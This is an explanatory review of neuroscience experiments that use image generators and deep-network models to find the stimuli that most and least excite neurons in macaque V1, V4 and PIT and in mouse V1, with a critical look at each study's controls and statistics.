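The V1 result is extremely one-sided, though it comes from only ten runs. BigGAN's images contain plenty of edges, so the problem is probably that individual edges are hard to control. Changing the code to rotate one edge inside a small receptive field also changes the rest of the animal in the picture.

This measure is somewhat unfair to BigGAN because it rewards improvement. BigGAN's first images drew stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. Comparing the final responses avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. Wang and Ponce scaled these responses so that the best generation in each session, from either search, had the value 1. DeePSim's final responses were significantly higher in V1 and V4. Among the V4 runs in which both searches succeeded,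 DeePSim averaged 0.90 and BigGAN 0.78. In PIT, both averaged 0.82.

They also counted the generations a search needed to reach 80% of its total gain. DeePSim took 10 generations in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in PIT. BigGAN showed no such rise from V4 to PIT, and in PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, it took about 18 generations against 22 for DeePSim. BigGAN's search has far fewer numbers to adjust, which may account for some of its speed.

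The two generators tied overall in PIT, but the sites' responses differed over time. PIT sites responded more to the DeePSim images from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more to the BigGAN images from 110 milliseconds onward. V4 sites responded more to the DeePSim images until 110 milliseconds, and about equally to both after that.

Wang and Ponce connect the late response to earlier findings that neurons' tuning can shift from local to more holistic information within a single response. This is plausible, but the two sets of images also differed in simpler ways, including contrast and sharpness, which can affect when a neuron fires. An experiment that matched these properties would strengthen the case.

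### One local feature or several unrelated ones?

At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two final images drew similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck resembled the curve in the DeePSim image. At another site, one image showed a dark round object with an orange-red centre, and the other was a patchwork of colours with a similar orange-red spot in the same place.

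Such pairs may arise because the site responds to a local feature that both pictures contain, or because it responds to several unrelated features, as a polysemantic unit does, and each generator produces a different one.

Wang and Ponce looked for shared features with attribution masks, which map the parts of the images that best predict the response. They passed all the images from a search through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer produces features at 13 by 13 positions in each image. At every position, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the site's responses from the features there. The mask shows how well each regression fit, measured by its adjusted R². If only the features near the bird's neck predicted the firing, the mask would be bright there and dark elsewhere.

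Masks from the two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for masks from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but the same-site correlation is weak, with one mask accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The masks also show where the important features are without identifying them. Two searches at the same site share a receptive field, and that alone could make their masks agree slightly.

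Other comparisons that did look at content also found small effects. Wang and Ponce measured how similar the two final images were by the activations they produced in a late layer of ResNet50. Similarity averaged 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for mismatched pairs, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in each group. If the scores follow bell-shaped curves, a same-site pair would be more similar than a mismatched one only about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The regression weights, which reflect what features mattered, had a median correlation of 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different ones. An index of how tightly visual similarity was concentrated in small patches was 0.0017 for the same site and 0.0016 for different ones.

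Wang and Ponce favour the shared local feature, because every one of these measures supported it and the resemblance was concentrated in patches instead of spread across the images. They add that several unrelated preferences may still contribute in certain time windows. The numbers fit that more cautious version best. A small average effect could mean either that every pair shares a little or that some sites have one clear feature and others have none. Recording the site's response to the bird's neck alone, and then to the bird without its neck, would be a more direct test.

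### Bells and ramps around the endpoint

Wang and Ponce also checked whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak. Using the two original monkeys and two more, they took the final code z* of a search and moved away from it along up to 20 directions:

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here v is a direction in the code and α is how far to move along it. They chose directions at right angles to one another, half in the category numbers and half in the other numbers, and adjusted the steps so that equal distances produced roughly equal visible changes.

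Suppose a neuron's response is highest at position 0 and falls off smoothly on both sides. If the search stops at 0, testing 0.4 in either direction gives a bell-shaped curve. If it stops at −0.6, the same test covers −1.0 to −0.2, where the response only rises, so the curve is a ramp.

The results largely followed this pattern. After searches that strongly raised firing, 342 curves showed significant changes in response, of which 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After searches that raised it less, there were 103 such curves, of which 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The rest had neither shape.

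Earlier studies had reported ramp-shaped tuning in face-selective neurons, and Wang and Ponce suggest that the shape found depends on where the tested images lie relative to the peak. But sites where the search failed may also have differed in other ways, such as having a weaker signal. A bell-shaped tuning curve shows only that the search reached a peak among BigGAN's images. There could be a higher peak among images that BigGAN rarely or never produces.

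### The same comparison in artificial networks

DeePSim drove units in artificial networks more strongly than BigGAN did, whereas the two generators tied in PIT. Wang and Ponce ran 97,730 gradient searches on units in two versions of ResNet-50, one trained to resist adversarial examples. The median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.115 with BigGAN. They also ran evolutionary searches on both of these networks and on two versions of EfficientNet-B6, with ten runs per generator for each unit. DeePSim gave higher activations at every layer. The gap narrowed in deeper layers but remained even in the output layer, whose units represent the same object categories that BigGAN learned to produce.

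Wang and Ponce attribute this to vision networks' known bias towards texture, and conclude that current networks lack some of PIT's flexibility. DeePSim's wider range of images could also explain the gap, since a more flexible generator has more ways to raise an activation. Wang and Ponce reply that such an advantage should appear in every brain area, but DeePSim's lead shrank from V1 to PIT.

That reply has some merit, but the length of the searches complicates it. DeePSim needed more generations to overtake BigGAN in deeper network layers, and searches in monkeys lasted only 10 to 60 generations. Wang and Ponce stopped when responses levelled off, so most searches had probably made most of their gains, but noisy responses can level off before the search reaches a peak. A longer run in PIT might have put DeePSim ahead there too.

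"Texture" and "object" are also only shorthand for the two generators. DeePSim and BigGAN differ in architecture, training objective, the kind of features their codes represent and how photographic their images look. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which of these differences affects the neurons' responses. They propose changing one at a time, for example by training the same generator with different objectives.

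## Checking the optimised image against the best natural photographs

An optimised image may drive a neuron hard without being the image the neuron prefers. The neuron might respond just as strongly to a photograph that nobody has shown it, or to any picture with the same contrast. Several checks can rule out such explanations, and each catches a different error:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
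| New presentations after choosing the images | An image won because of a lucky measurement |
| Equal contrast | The neuron responds to strong light and dark, whatever the pattern |
| Equal size and position | One image covers the receptive field better than the other |
| The best photographs according to the same model | The photographs never had much chance |
| Images optimised for other neurons | The neuron responds to anything with a synthetic look |
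| Evidence that the cell is still the same | An image made for one neuron meets its neighbour |

A difference in contrast alone can reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose a unit's response is the image's contrast multiplied by how well its pattern matches the unit's weights. An image with a perfect match of 1 and a contrast of 1 gives a response of 1, but an image with a match of 0.6 and a contrast of 2 gives 1.2.

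### Why the winning measurement is too high

Suppose an experimenter shows a neuron 1,000 photographs once each. The neuron's average response to every photograph is 10 spikes per second, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 3. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring photograph will score about 10 + 3.24 × 3 = 19.7. It looks twice as effective as a typical photograph, but on a second showing it will score about 10.

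An optimised image that truly evokes 15 spikes per second would probably rank below this photograph if the experimenter used the original scores. The bias can also favour the optimised images. If the experimenter shows 7,500 synthetic images once each during a search and compares their highest score with the highest from 40 photographs, noise alone gives about 21 for the synthetic images and 16.5 for the photographs.

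Showing every photograph ten times before choosing reduces the bias, but the highest average will still be about 13. Averaging the winning score with new ones also leaves some bias, since 19.7 and nine new scores around 10 average about 11. A fair comparison uses only responses recorded after the photograph is chosen. With ten new presentations of each image, the photograph should average 10 and the optimised image 15, with a standard error of about 1.3 on the difference.

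The same thing happens when the photographs' true responses differ. If those responses also have a standard deviation of 3, the highest measurement will be about 23.7, but only half of its lead over the average is real. Showing that photograph again would give a response of about 16.9.

### Fifty-five neurons in V4

Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, ran inception loops on single V4 neurons and applied nearly all of these checks. They recorded with a silicon probe, a thin needle with 32 contacts spread over 1.9 millimetres. In 100 sessions with two macaques, they isolated 1,224 neurons (1,244 elsewhere in the paper) and measured their responses to greyscale photographs. Their predictive model used features from a middle layer of ResNet-50, an image-classification network, and learned only a readout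 for each neuron.

For 75 photographs held back from training, the mean correlation between the model's predictions and each neuron's average responses was 0.43, so the model accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in those averages. Noise explains little of the shortfall. Each photograph appeared 40 to 50 times, and about a third of the variance in a typical neuron's single responses came from the image, so a perfect model would have scored about 0.98. Because the model is this incomplete, its MEIs are weak evidence of what the neurons prefer until someone has shown them to the neurons.

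Willeke and colleagues did this in 24 sessions with one monkey. Each session began with 9,000 presentations of photographs. While the probe stayed in place and kept recording, they trained the models, picked the six best-predicted neurons and made their MEIs. They then showed the monkey one MEI per neuron, along with the controls, 10 or 20 times each (the paper gives both numbers).

To check that each neuron was the same throughout the session, they sorted the spikes twice, once for the first part of the session and once for the whole recording. At least 95% of a neuron's spikes in the first sorting had to go to a single neuron in the second, and the reverse also had to hold. The reverse test detects cases where the second sorting merges two cells. If all 1,000 spikes from cell A go to a neuron that also includes 1,000 spikes from cell B, the forward test gives 100% but the reverse test gives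 only 50%. They found 82 matched neurons and dropped 27 because their responses to the 75 repeated photographs correlated at less than 0.5 between the two parts of the session, which left 55.

Willeke and colleagues used crops of natural photographs as controls. For each neuron, they took 5,000 photographs that the model had not been trained on, cropped each one to the outlines of ten of the neuron's MEIs, and matched the contrast. They kept the seven crops for which the model predicted the highest responses. These crops looked a lot like the MEIs.

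The neurons still responded more to their own MEIs than to these crops (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸), and more than to the MEIs and crops chosen for other neurons. Willeke and colleagues scaled each neuron's responses to its peak, so their comparison doesn't give the margin in spikes per second. But with 55 neurons, a p-value this small means the average advantage was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across neurons. If the advantages follow a bell curve, roughly four in five neurons responded more to the MEI than to the crops.

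The model also predicted responses to the MEIs and crops as accurately as responses to full photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 in both cases. Bashivan and colleagues' recording sites in V4 could mix signals from several cells, but these results indicate that complicated optimised images are not just a by-product of such mixing.

### How hard were the controls to beat?

The statistical test uses one number per neuron for the MEI and one for the controls, so Willeke and colleagues presumably averaged the seven crops, and that average is easier to exceed than the value for the best crop.

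As a rough calculation, suppose a neuron's true responses to the 5,000 crops follow a bell curve, and the model's predictions correlate with them at 0.61. The neuron's best crop would lie about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the crop the model ranks first would lie only 0.61 times as far above it, at about 2.2. The model's top seven crops would average about 2.0, and the best of those seven would reach about 3.

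Testing seven crops instead of one therefore makes up for much of the loss caused by the model's errors, provided that the MEI is compared with the best of the seven. To keep chance from inflating the best crop's measured response, an experimenter could choose the crop using half of the presentations and measure it on the other half. The current result shows that MEIs beat closely matched natural crops on average. Some of the 5,000 photographs might still have done as well as the MEI, especially with a size or outline chosen for each photograph.

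The 55 neurons are also a favourable sample. They remained from up to 144 candidates, and the model predicted their responses much better than those of the whole population (0.61 against 0.43). For the larger population, Willeke and colleagues used a variant of the search that optimises a transparency mask together with the image. It blends the masked image with random photographs, and only the parts that matter to the model neuron stay opaque. They tested this variant in only the last 8 of the 24 sessions, though they report similar success.

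### Neurons along one probe

In V1, neurons stacked vertically in the cortex tend to prefer the same orientation, an arrangement called a column. Researchers have not settled whether V4 has columns for more complicated patterns. Willeke and colleagues inserted their probe roughly at right angles to the surface, so the neurons from one session came from different depths at nearly the same spot. These neurons' MEIs often looked alike. Most showed oriented, comb-like patterns in one session, curved edges in another, and grids in a third.

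To test this impression, the group showed 25 people two sets of nine MEIs, one from a single session and one drawn at random from other sessions, and asked which set looked more consistent. Over 50 sessions, the viewers chose correctly 73% of the time (chance was 50%), with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between sessions. If viewers were always right on obvious sessions and guessed on the rest, 73% would correspond to 46% of sessions being obvious. All the viewers were lab members who knew what an MEI was but did not know where the images came from.

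The group also trained a network to place each MEI as a point on a plane. Training placed rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the same MEI close together, and MEIs of different neurons far apart. The analysis covered 19,688 MEIs from the 889 neurons that the model predicted best. Training used no session information and pushed apart neurons from the same session as much as any others. Even so, neurons from the same session ended up closer together than neurons from different sessions (p < 4 × 10⁻⁵). Of the sessions with more than 12 neurons that the model predicted with a correlation above 0.4, half showed the effect individually, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

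A clustering algorithm then divided the points into 17 groups, which included eye-like patterns, grids and fur. Willeke and colleagues checked the groups with a different measure, the responses that the model predicted for each MEI across all 889 neurons. Within every group, these responses were more alike than they were between groups. The groups are a useful catalogue, but they don't show that V4 contains 17 types of neuron, because a smooth continuum would also pass this check. If someone sorted people by height into 17 bands, the members of each band would be closer in height to one another than to everyone else, although there are no natural gaps.

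Many of the groups resembled the feature visualisations of early units in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand into categories such as "oriented fur" and "eyes/circles/loops". Willeke and colleagues took the resemblance as a sign that brains and networks may encode images in similar ways.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the paper by Willeke and colleagues in February 2026 without revisions, alongside two public reviews. It called the evidence "generally solid" and asked for more controls. The paper only partly addresses some of the reviewers' objections.

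Both reviewers saw a risk of circularity in the comparison with networks. The predictive model used fixed visual features from ResNet-50 instead of learning its own from V4, so every MEI shows some weighted combination of ResNet features. ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 both learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so images optimised with either would probably look somewhat alike even if V4 worked quite differently. One reviewer proposed looking at the groups of images that ResNet-50 produces before it is fitted to the neurons. If the same fur, grids and eyes appear in similar proportions, the resemblance is little evidence about the brain. The paper notes that ResNet-50 had probably already been trained on the photographs in the experiment, but it doesn't include the comparison the reviewer proposed.

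The objection is much weaker against the closed-loop result, because real neurons responded more to the MEIs than to the crops. It also doesn't easily explain why neurons on one probe look alike, since every session used the same ResNet features.

The reviewers also objected that ResNet-50 was the only architecture. Willeke and colleagues had compared different layers and training variants of ResNet and averaged five fitted models, but all five used the same features. The concern is realistic because Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that gradient ascent images transfer less well than diffusion images to V4 models of other designs. Testing a second architecture, such as a vision transformer, would show which details of the MEIs reflect the neurons rather than ResNet-50.

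The claim about shared preferences is most vulnerable to another objection, which is that signals along a probe can be correlated for technical reasons, such as a shared electrical reference. Suppose interference adds a few spikes on every contact while a photograph of a fence is on the screen. Each training photograph appeared only once, so the model can't be used to separate the extra spikes from a real response. It would then predict a slight preference for fences in every neuron in the session, and their MEIs may all contain a faint grid.

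Such accidents should mostly cancel out over thousands of photographs, and they are unlikely to produce sessions as uniform as some in the paper. But an analyst can easily measure the problem by using the repeated photographs to compare one neuron's responses on odd-numbered presentations with its neighbour's on even-numbered ones. This removes noise that the two neurons share within a presentation, so any remaining similarity comes from the images.

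The second reviewer also wanted to see the receptive fields. The recordings covered positions from 1.7 to 18.3 degrees from the centre of gaze, and receptive fields grow with that distance. The MEIs of neurons in one session might be equally coarse only because the neurons' receptive fields are about the same size, and human viewers could have noticed that shared coarseness. This objection applies less to the network that placed the MEIs on a plane, because it had learned to ignore moderate changes of size.

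Willeke and colleagues call the pattern "columnar-like" and say that it isn't direct anatomical evidence for columns. They explain the mixed sessions by tilted probes, or by places where regions with different preferences meet, as happens in V1. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the idea of columns hard to refute, because a uniform session counts as a column, a mixed one counts as a boundary, and nobody knows how many boundaries to expect.

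### Maps of the surface of V4

Evidence from other methods supports local clustering. According to *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas*, V4 neurons were already known to cluster by their preferences for colour, orientation, curvature and binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views.

In *Large-scale calcium imaging reveals a systematic V4 map for encoding natural scenes* (2024), Wang, Lee and colleagues mapped V4 with a camera instead of electrodes. They filmed the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein through a 10-millimetre-wide window in three macaques while each animal saw at least 17,900 colour photographs. They trained a model to predict the response at each point on a 0.09-millimetre grid, then used it to find the nine of 50,000 photographs with the highest predicted response at each point. These photographs were often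 similar for neighbouring points, which formed patches for particular colours, textures, edges, round objects and faces.

The researchers checked the patches with new recordings in two of the monkeys, using 16 photographs per patch. The agreement between the measured and predicted maps was 77.9% in one animal and 87.3% in the other. The images were chosen before these recordings, so lucky measurements can't explain the agreement.

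The features of a classification network probably can't explain it either. The model behind the map partly inherited such features, but the new recordings tested its predictions on the cortex. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on the V4 recordings reached 68.8% of the achievable accuracy, about the same as a model built on ImageNet features, which reached 68.2%. The model behind the map reached 73.1%.

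Wang, Lee and colleagues ran a more specific test by masking parts of the photographs. In 12 pictures that drove a face patch, they covered either the small region that the model marked as critical or everything else. Covering the small region reduced the response more. In the model, they also compared keeping only the critical region with keeping only the rest, and measured how much of the receptive field the region had to fill for the two responses to match. This fraction was small for patches that preferred shapes or parts of faces and large for patches that preferred textures.

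But each point on the map averages hundreds of neurons, and single cells varied much more. The group used a two-photon microscope to record individual cells in 20 small areas. The average response of the cells in an area correlated with the camera's signal at about 0.75, but single cells correlated with it at only 0.25 in one monkey and 0.32 in the other. Knowing which patch a neuron lies in therefore can't replace finding its own MEI. The microscope also reached only 0.3 millimetres below the surface, so the map can't show whether the patches extend down as columns.

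Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes Using Deep Learning*, then tested the same model with outlines, textures and about 30,000 pictures of solid shapes. Points that preferred outlines also tended to prefer solid objects, while points that preferred textures tended to prefer flat surfaces. The two kinds of points formed interleaved clusters. These results add detail to the map but aren't independent support, because all the responses came from the model.

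The main evidence against columns comes from Neuropixels, probes with very densely packed contacts. Kim, Namima and colleagues used them in V4 and report that neurons encoding shape and texture form sparse clusters there rather than columns. The V2 recordings in *Functional clusters for shape, texture, and motion encoding in macaque V2* are also consistent with a shift from columns in the early areas to sparse clusters in V4.

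Willeke and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from stimulus complexity. Neurons that all prefer grids, but at different angles, would look unrelated when tested with simple gratings but similar when their MEIs are compared. The two kinds of study also compare different things, since two neurons can have similar MEIs and still rank most other images differently. Recording the same neurons with one dense probe while showing both sets of stimuli would distinguish these explanations.

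## Mapping what surrounds the peak: invariance, suppression and context

Two neurons can share a best image and still respond very differently to other images. The energy model, a standard description of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell, shows how. The model cell has two filters, a and b, and its response is

r = (a · x)² + (b · x)²

The filters a and b each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the image x also has length 1. The response reaches its maximum of 1 at x = a, at x = b, and at every mixture cos(t)a + sin(t)b, because cos²(t) + sin²(t) = 1, so the images that produce the maximum response form a circle.

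If a and b are striped patches offset by a quarter of a cycle, changing t slides the stripes sideways. The image is a at t = 0, b at 90 degrees, and the photographic negative of a at 180 degrees. The cell's response depends on the angle and width of the stripes but not on their position.

Gradient ascent finds only one of these images, the one nearest its starting point. The gradient is 2(a · x)a + 2(b · x)b, so each step multiplies the amounts of a and b in the image by the same factor, and the rescaling shrinks everything else. If the starting noise contains 0.03 of a and 0.04 of b, the search ends at 0.6a + 0.8b. A simple cell with the single filter 0.6a + 0.8b has the same best image. But sliding the stripes by a quarter of a cycle reduces the simple cell's response to 0 and leaves the complex cell's at 1.

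Restarting the search from different noise would reveal the circle in this case, but only because all its images produce exactly the same response. Suppose the response is (a · x)² + 0.9(b · x)² instead. Nearly every search then ends at a or its negative, although b still gives 90% of the maximum. Walker and colleagues' repeated searches led to the same shape for each neuron, but that doesn't rule out a wide range of other images that are almost as effective.

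### Twenty images for one neuron

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used inception loops to look for these other images in mouse V1. Their models of 33,714 neurons from 14 mice reached a median normalised correlation of 0.71. For each neuron they studied, they made an MEI and then 20 "varied exciting inputs", which differ from one another as much as possible while each keeps a predicted response of at least 85% of the response to the MEI.

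The search starts from 20 copies of the MEI with different noise added, and it minimises

L = mean of max(0.85 − r_i / r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(I_i, I_j)

r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the pixel-wise distance between two images. The first term penalises images whose predicted response is below 85% of r_MEI and is zero for the rest. The second rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set. Ding and colleagues tried many values of λ for each neuron and kept the largest one that left all 20 images above 85%.

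Rewarding the average distance between images would not work as well, because the images could gather in clusters. Suppose 20 images lie on a line from 0 to 1. Their average distance is 0.53 with ten at each end and only 0.37 with even spacing, even though the clusters contain just two different images. The smallest distance is 0 for the clusters and 0.05 for even spacing, so rewarding the smallest distance spreads the images out.

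As expected, the method produced nearly identical striped patches for simulated simple cells, and the same stripes in different positions for simulated complex cells. Ding and colleagues then scaled the average distance between images in a set so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The scores of 10,228 real neurons formed a continuum between the two.

The images were more informative than the scores. For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical, and for a few, they showed stripes that shifted from one image to the next, as they would for complex cells. Other neurons had images that looked like different crops from one sheet of texture. For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same while the rest varied in this way.

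### Do the varied images excite the real neurons?

Ding and colleagues showed the images to the mice and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response to a neuron's 20 varied images was 75% of its response to the MEI, whereas the model had predicted at least 85%. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the search tends to select images whose effect the model overestimates.

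Because an average of 75% could include a few images that failed completely, Ding and colleagues showed ten varied images per neuron 20 times each in two of the mice. Only 18.4% of these 1,490 images drew significantly less than 85% of the MEI response. However, a moderate shortfall can easily go undetected with 20 presentations, and a calculation that allowed for this put the typical response to a single image at 64% to 73%.

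Mice have poor eyesight, so the 20 images might look alike to them. To check, the group trained a classifier to distinguish between two of a neuron's varied images using the activity of the whole recorded population. Its median accuracy was 80%, where chance is 50%. V1 as a whole therefore distinguishes images that one of its neurons responds to almost equally.

Closeness to the MEI is not enough to explain why the varied images work, as the energy model shows. In that model, two images equally far from a can produce different responses. Turning the image 60 degrees from a towards b leaves the response at 1, but turning it 60 degrees towards an unrelated pattern reduces the response to cos²(60°), or 0.25.

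For 318 neurons in five mice, the group made control images by changing each neuron's MEI in random directions, and selected others from a large collection of natural image patches. Every control was closer to the MEI than any of the neuron's varied images were. Even so, the changed MEIs evoked only 55% as strong a response as the varied images, and the natural patches 63%. The search had found particular directions in which a neuron's response falls slowly, and random changes to the MEI would mostly miss them.

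Photographs would also miss most of these images. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops of natural photographs through the model, with their contrast matched to that of the MEI. Only 0.006% of the crops reached 85% of the predicted MEI response, and 0.17% exceeded 64%. A random sample of 5,000 crops would therefore contain an average of 0.3 that reached the 85% level for a given neuron. The rate varied greatly between neurons. The average of 0.006% corresponds to about 2,500 of the 41 million crops, but only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 crops at that level, so a minority of neurons must account for most of them.

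The few effective crops looked much like the synthetic images but were less varied. This suggests that the invariances matter for natural scenes, although the mice did not see those 41 million crops and the counts depend on the model's accuracy.

### A receptive field in two parts

Ding and colleagues call the mixed pattern "bipartite invariance". In one part of the receptive field, the neuron needs a particular pattern in a particular place. In the other, it responds to almost any crop of a preferred texture. They described a varied image as

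image = m_V T + m_F MEI

where m_V and m_F are masks that select the variable and fixed parts. The fixed part comes straight from the MEI, and the variable part is a random crop of T, a larger sheet of texture that the search optimises. To place the boundary, they started from the pixels that differed most across the 20 varied images and expanded the variable part from there. A larger variable part allows more variety but lowers the predicted response, so they chose the size with the best balance.

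They then tested this description on real neurons by changing or removing each part:

| Image | Response | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Texture crops over the whole receptive field | 31% | Varied images |
| Fixed part plus texture crops | 86% | Varied images |
| MEI with the fixed part hidden | 74% | Complete MEI |
| MEI with the variable part hidden | 33% | Complete MEI |
| Fixed part replaced by random photograph patches | 55% | Fixed part plus texture crops |
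| Texture replaced by another neuron's texture | 74% | Fixed part plus texture crops |

The gap between 31% and 86% is the best evidence that the fixed part matters. The variable part also matters, since hiding it removed two thirds of the response. The neuron responds strongly only when that part contains a texture, though many different crops of the texture work.

Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis with Neuropixels recordings to test whether two-part receptive fields arose because the recorded signal mixed a cell that needs a fixed pattern with a neighbour that responds to texture. They found similar amounts of invariance, which did not depend on how contaminated each neuron's signal seemed to be. Models trained on trials with small or large eye movements also gave similar results. Images that blended a fixed pattern and a texture over the whole field, with no boundary, were less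 effective.

### Object boundaries and wiring

In most of the model neurons (77%), the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Such a neuron might respond well where a finely textured object meets a smoother background. Ding and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. They ran over a million crops through models of 1,200 neurons and compared the 100 most effective crops for each neuron with 100 random ones. The division between bird and background matched the two parts of the receptive field significantly better in the effective crops for 51% of the neurons, and significantly worse for 5%.

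They also filled the birds and backgrounds with gratings. For 99.1% of the neurons, the best crop came from an image with different gratings in the two regions, compared with 17% of simulated simple cells and 25% of simulated complex cells. Picking at random would give 75%, because three of the four types of image had a boundary, so the comparison with simulated cells is more informative than the 99.1% alone. The variable part also matched whichever region had the finer grating, whether that was the bird or the background. These neurons may help to find boundaries, but the result doesn't show that they distinguish objects from backgrounds.

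All the boundary tests used the model, and no mouse saw the birds or the gratings. Some of the effects were also small. The median correlation between fineness of detail and predicted response was 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells get their tolerance to position by combining simple cells with the same preferred orientation. If cortical neurons build up invariance in this way, a neuron should be more invariant than the neurons that send it signals. Ding and colleagues looked for this difference in the MICrONS wiring data. They compared 706 connected pairs, formed by 19 sending neurons, with 18,162 pairs in which the cells' branches passed within 5 micrometres of each other without connecting.

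Receiving neurons had higher invariance scores than senders, by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in unconnected pairs (p = 0.04). Most of this difference was therefore unrelated to whether the cells were connected, perhaps because the 19 senders had lower scores than typical neurons nearby. Senders with lower invariance also formed more connections for the same amount of contact, but this correlation (−0.49, p = 0.03) is based on the same 19 cells.

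The invariance scores add further uncertainty. The group could not show the MICrONS mouse new images, so they trained one model on its responses to videos, used that model to predict responses to photographs, and trained a second model on the predictions. When they tested this procedure in three other mice, the varied images worked well, evoking 80% of the MEI response. But the neurons' invariance scores correlated at only 0.46 with scores from a model trained directly on responses to photographs. The wiring results are therefore consistent with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal but support it only weakly.

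### The images that a neuron responds to least

In the bipartite neurons, filling the fixed part with random photograph patches reduced the response more than masking it did. This may be partly because the masks left a little of that part visible. Another possible reason is that some patterns suppress a neuron rather than just failing to excite it.

A neuron can only show suppression if it fires without a stimulus. A cell that fires 20 spikes per second to a grey screen can drop to 5, but one that fires once per second can barely drop. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each neuron's responses with its firing rate before the images appeared.

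They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two macaques for each area, and trained predictive models on the responses to photographs and, in some V4 sessions, computer-rendered scenes. They kept the neurons for which predicted and average recorded responses correlated above 0.4. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%), so the V4 results come from the half of the neurons that the model predicted best.

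They then predicted each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs and calculated the skewness of those responses, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. Skewness is 0 for a bell curve and 2 for an exponential distribution, in which most responses are weak and a few are strong. A neuron with high skewness is "sparse", meaning that few images excite it strongly. In both areas, neurons ranged continuously from sparse to non-sparse. Neurons that fired more to the grey screen tended to be less sparse. The group used a skewness of 2 as a practical dividing line, which classified 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons as non-sparse.

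For the non-sparse neurons, the researchers used gradient ascent to find the MEI and gradient descent to find the "least exciting input", the image with the lowest predicted response. They also picked the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. All images had the same total contrast inside the receptive field, so the search couldn't lower the response by fading the picture to grey.

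In V1, the most exciting images showed edges and stripes, as expected. The least exciting images were also clearly structured. Some had stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, consistent with cross-orientation suppression, a known effect in which adding a grating at right angles to the preferred one lowers the response. Others differed from the preferred pattern in stripe width, stripe position or texture, or were rotated by a smaller angle. In V4, the preferred images included curved contours, eye-like shapes and branching patterns, and the least exciting ones showed different contours, colours or textures that were just as coherent.

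The textbook models of V1 cells do not predict these suppressive images. A unit that sums its inputs with weights w responds least, at a fixed contrast, to −w, the photographic negative of its best image. The energy model gives a response of 0 to any image that contains neither a nor b, and those images have nothing else in common. Karantzas and colleagues ran 200,000 images through simulations of both kinds of cell. The least effective images for the simple cell had the preferred orientation with the stripes shifted, while those for the complex cell were a mixture of unrelated images.

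This control rules out only the idealised cells. Adding one suppressive filter c to the energy model is enough to give it a structured least exciting image:

r = r₀ + (a · x)² + (b · x)² − (c · x)²

If c is at right angles to a and b, and the baseline r₀ is at least 1, the lowest response comes from c or its negative. The results therefore suggest that many neurons have something like c, but they don't show that each neuron has only one such pattern, or how c relates to a and b. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent opposition between what excited a neuron and what suppressed it, but they had not yet measured this.

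### How much of the suppression is real?

The monkeys did not see the least exciting images, so the direct evidence comes from photographs that the group held back from training, 75 for V1 and the same 75 in both colour and grey for V4. For each neuron, the group took the photograph with the lowest predicted response and checked the recorded response. It was generally below the baseline in non-sparse neurons, but in sparse neurons it could fall almost anywhere in the neuron's range, because those neurons hardly respond to most images and the model had little to predict.

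Some photographs therefore lower the firing of non-sparse neurons, and the models can identify them. It is still only a prediction that the synthetic images would lower it further. Separate models, including one for V4 with a quite different design, made the same prediction, but they were trained on the same recordings and so may share errors.

The baseline is another weak point. The group measured it during the grey screen before the first image, but the monkeys then saw 15 images in a row for 120 milliseconds each, with no gaps. A neuron may fire less than usual just after a strong response, so an image that has no effect itself could seem suppressive because of the images before it. This could explain a general drop below the baseline, but it doesn't easily explain why particular patterns produce the lowest responses. Showing the least exciting image after a grey screen, or laying it over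 the MEI, would be a much better test.

Karantzas and colleagues also claim that a non-sparse neuron's response varies roughly linearly between its two extremes. To test this in V4, they used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of image similarity, to measure how similar each of about 200,000 images was to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating one. A linear regression on these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. With random images as the two reference points, it explained 4% and 2%.

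Replacing only the least activating image also made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons, but hardly changed them for sparse ones. The most and least activating images are therefore both useful for describing a non-sparse neuron. But the regression explained only 23% of the variance, even though it was predicting the model's own output, so a single line between the two images is a rough summary of what such a neuron does.

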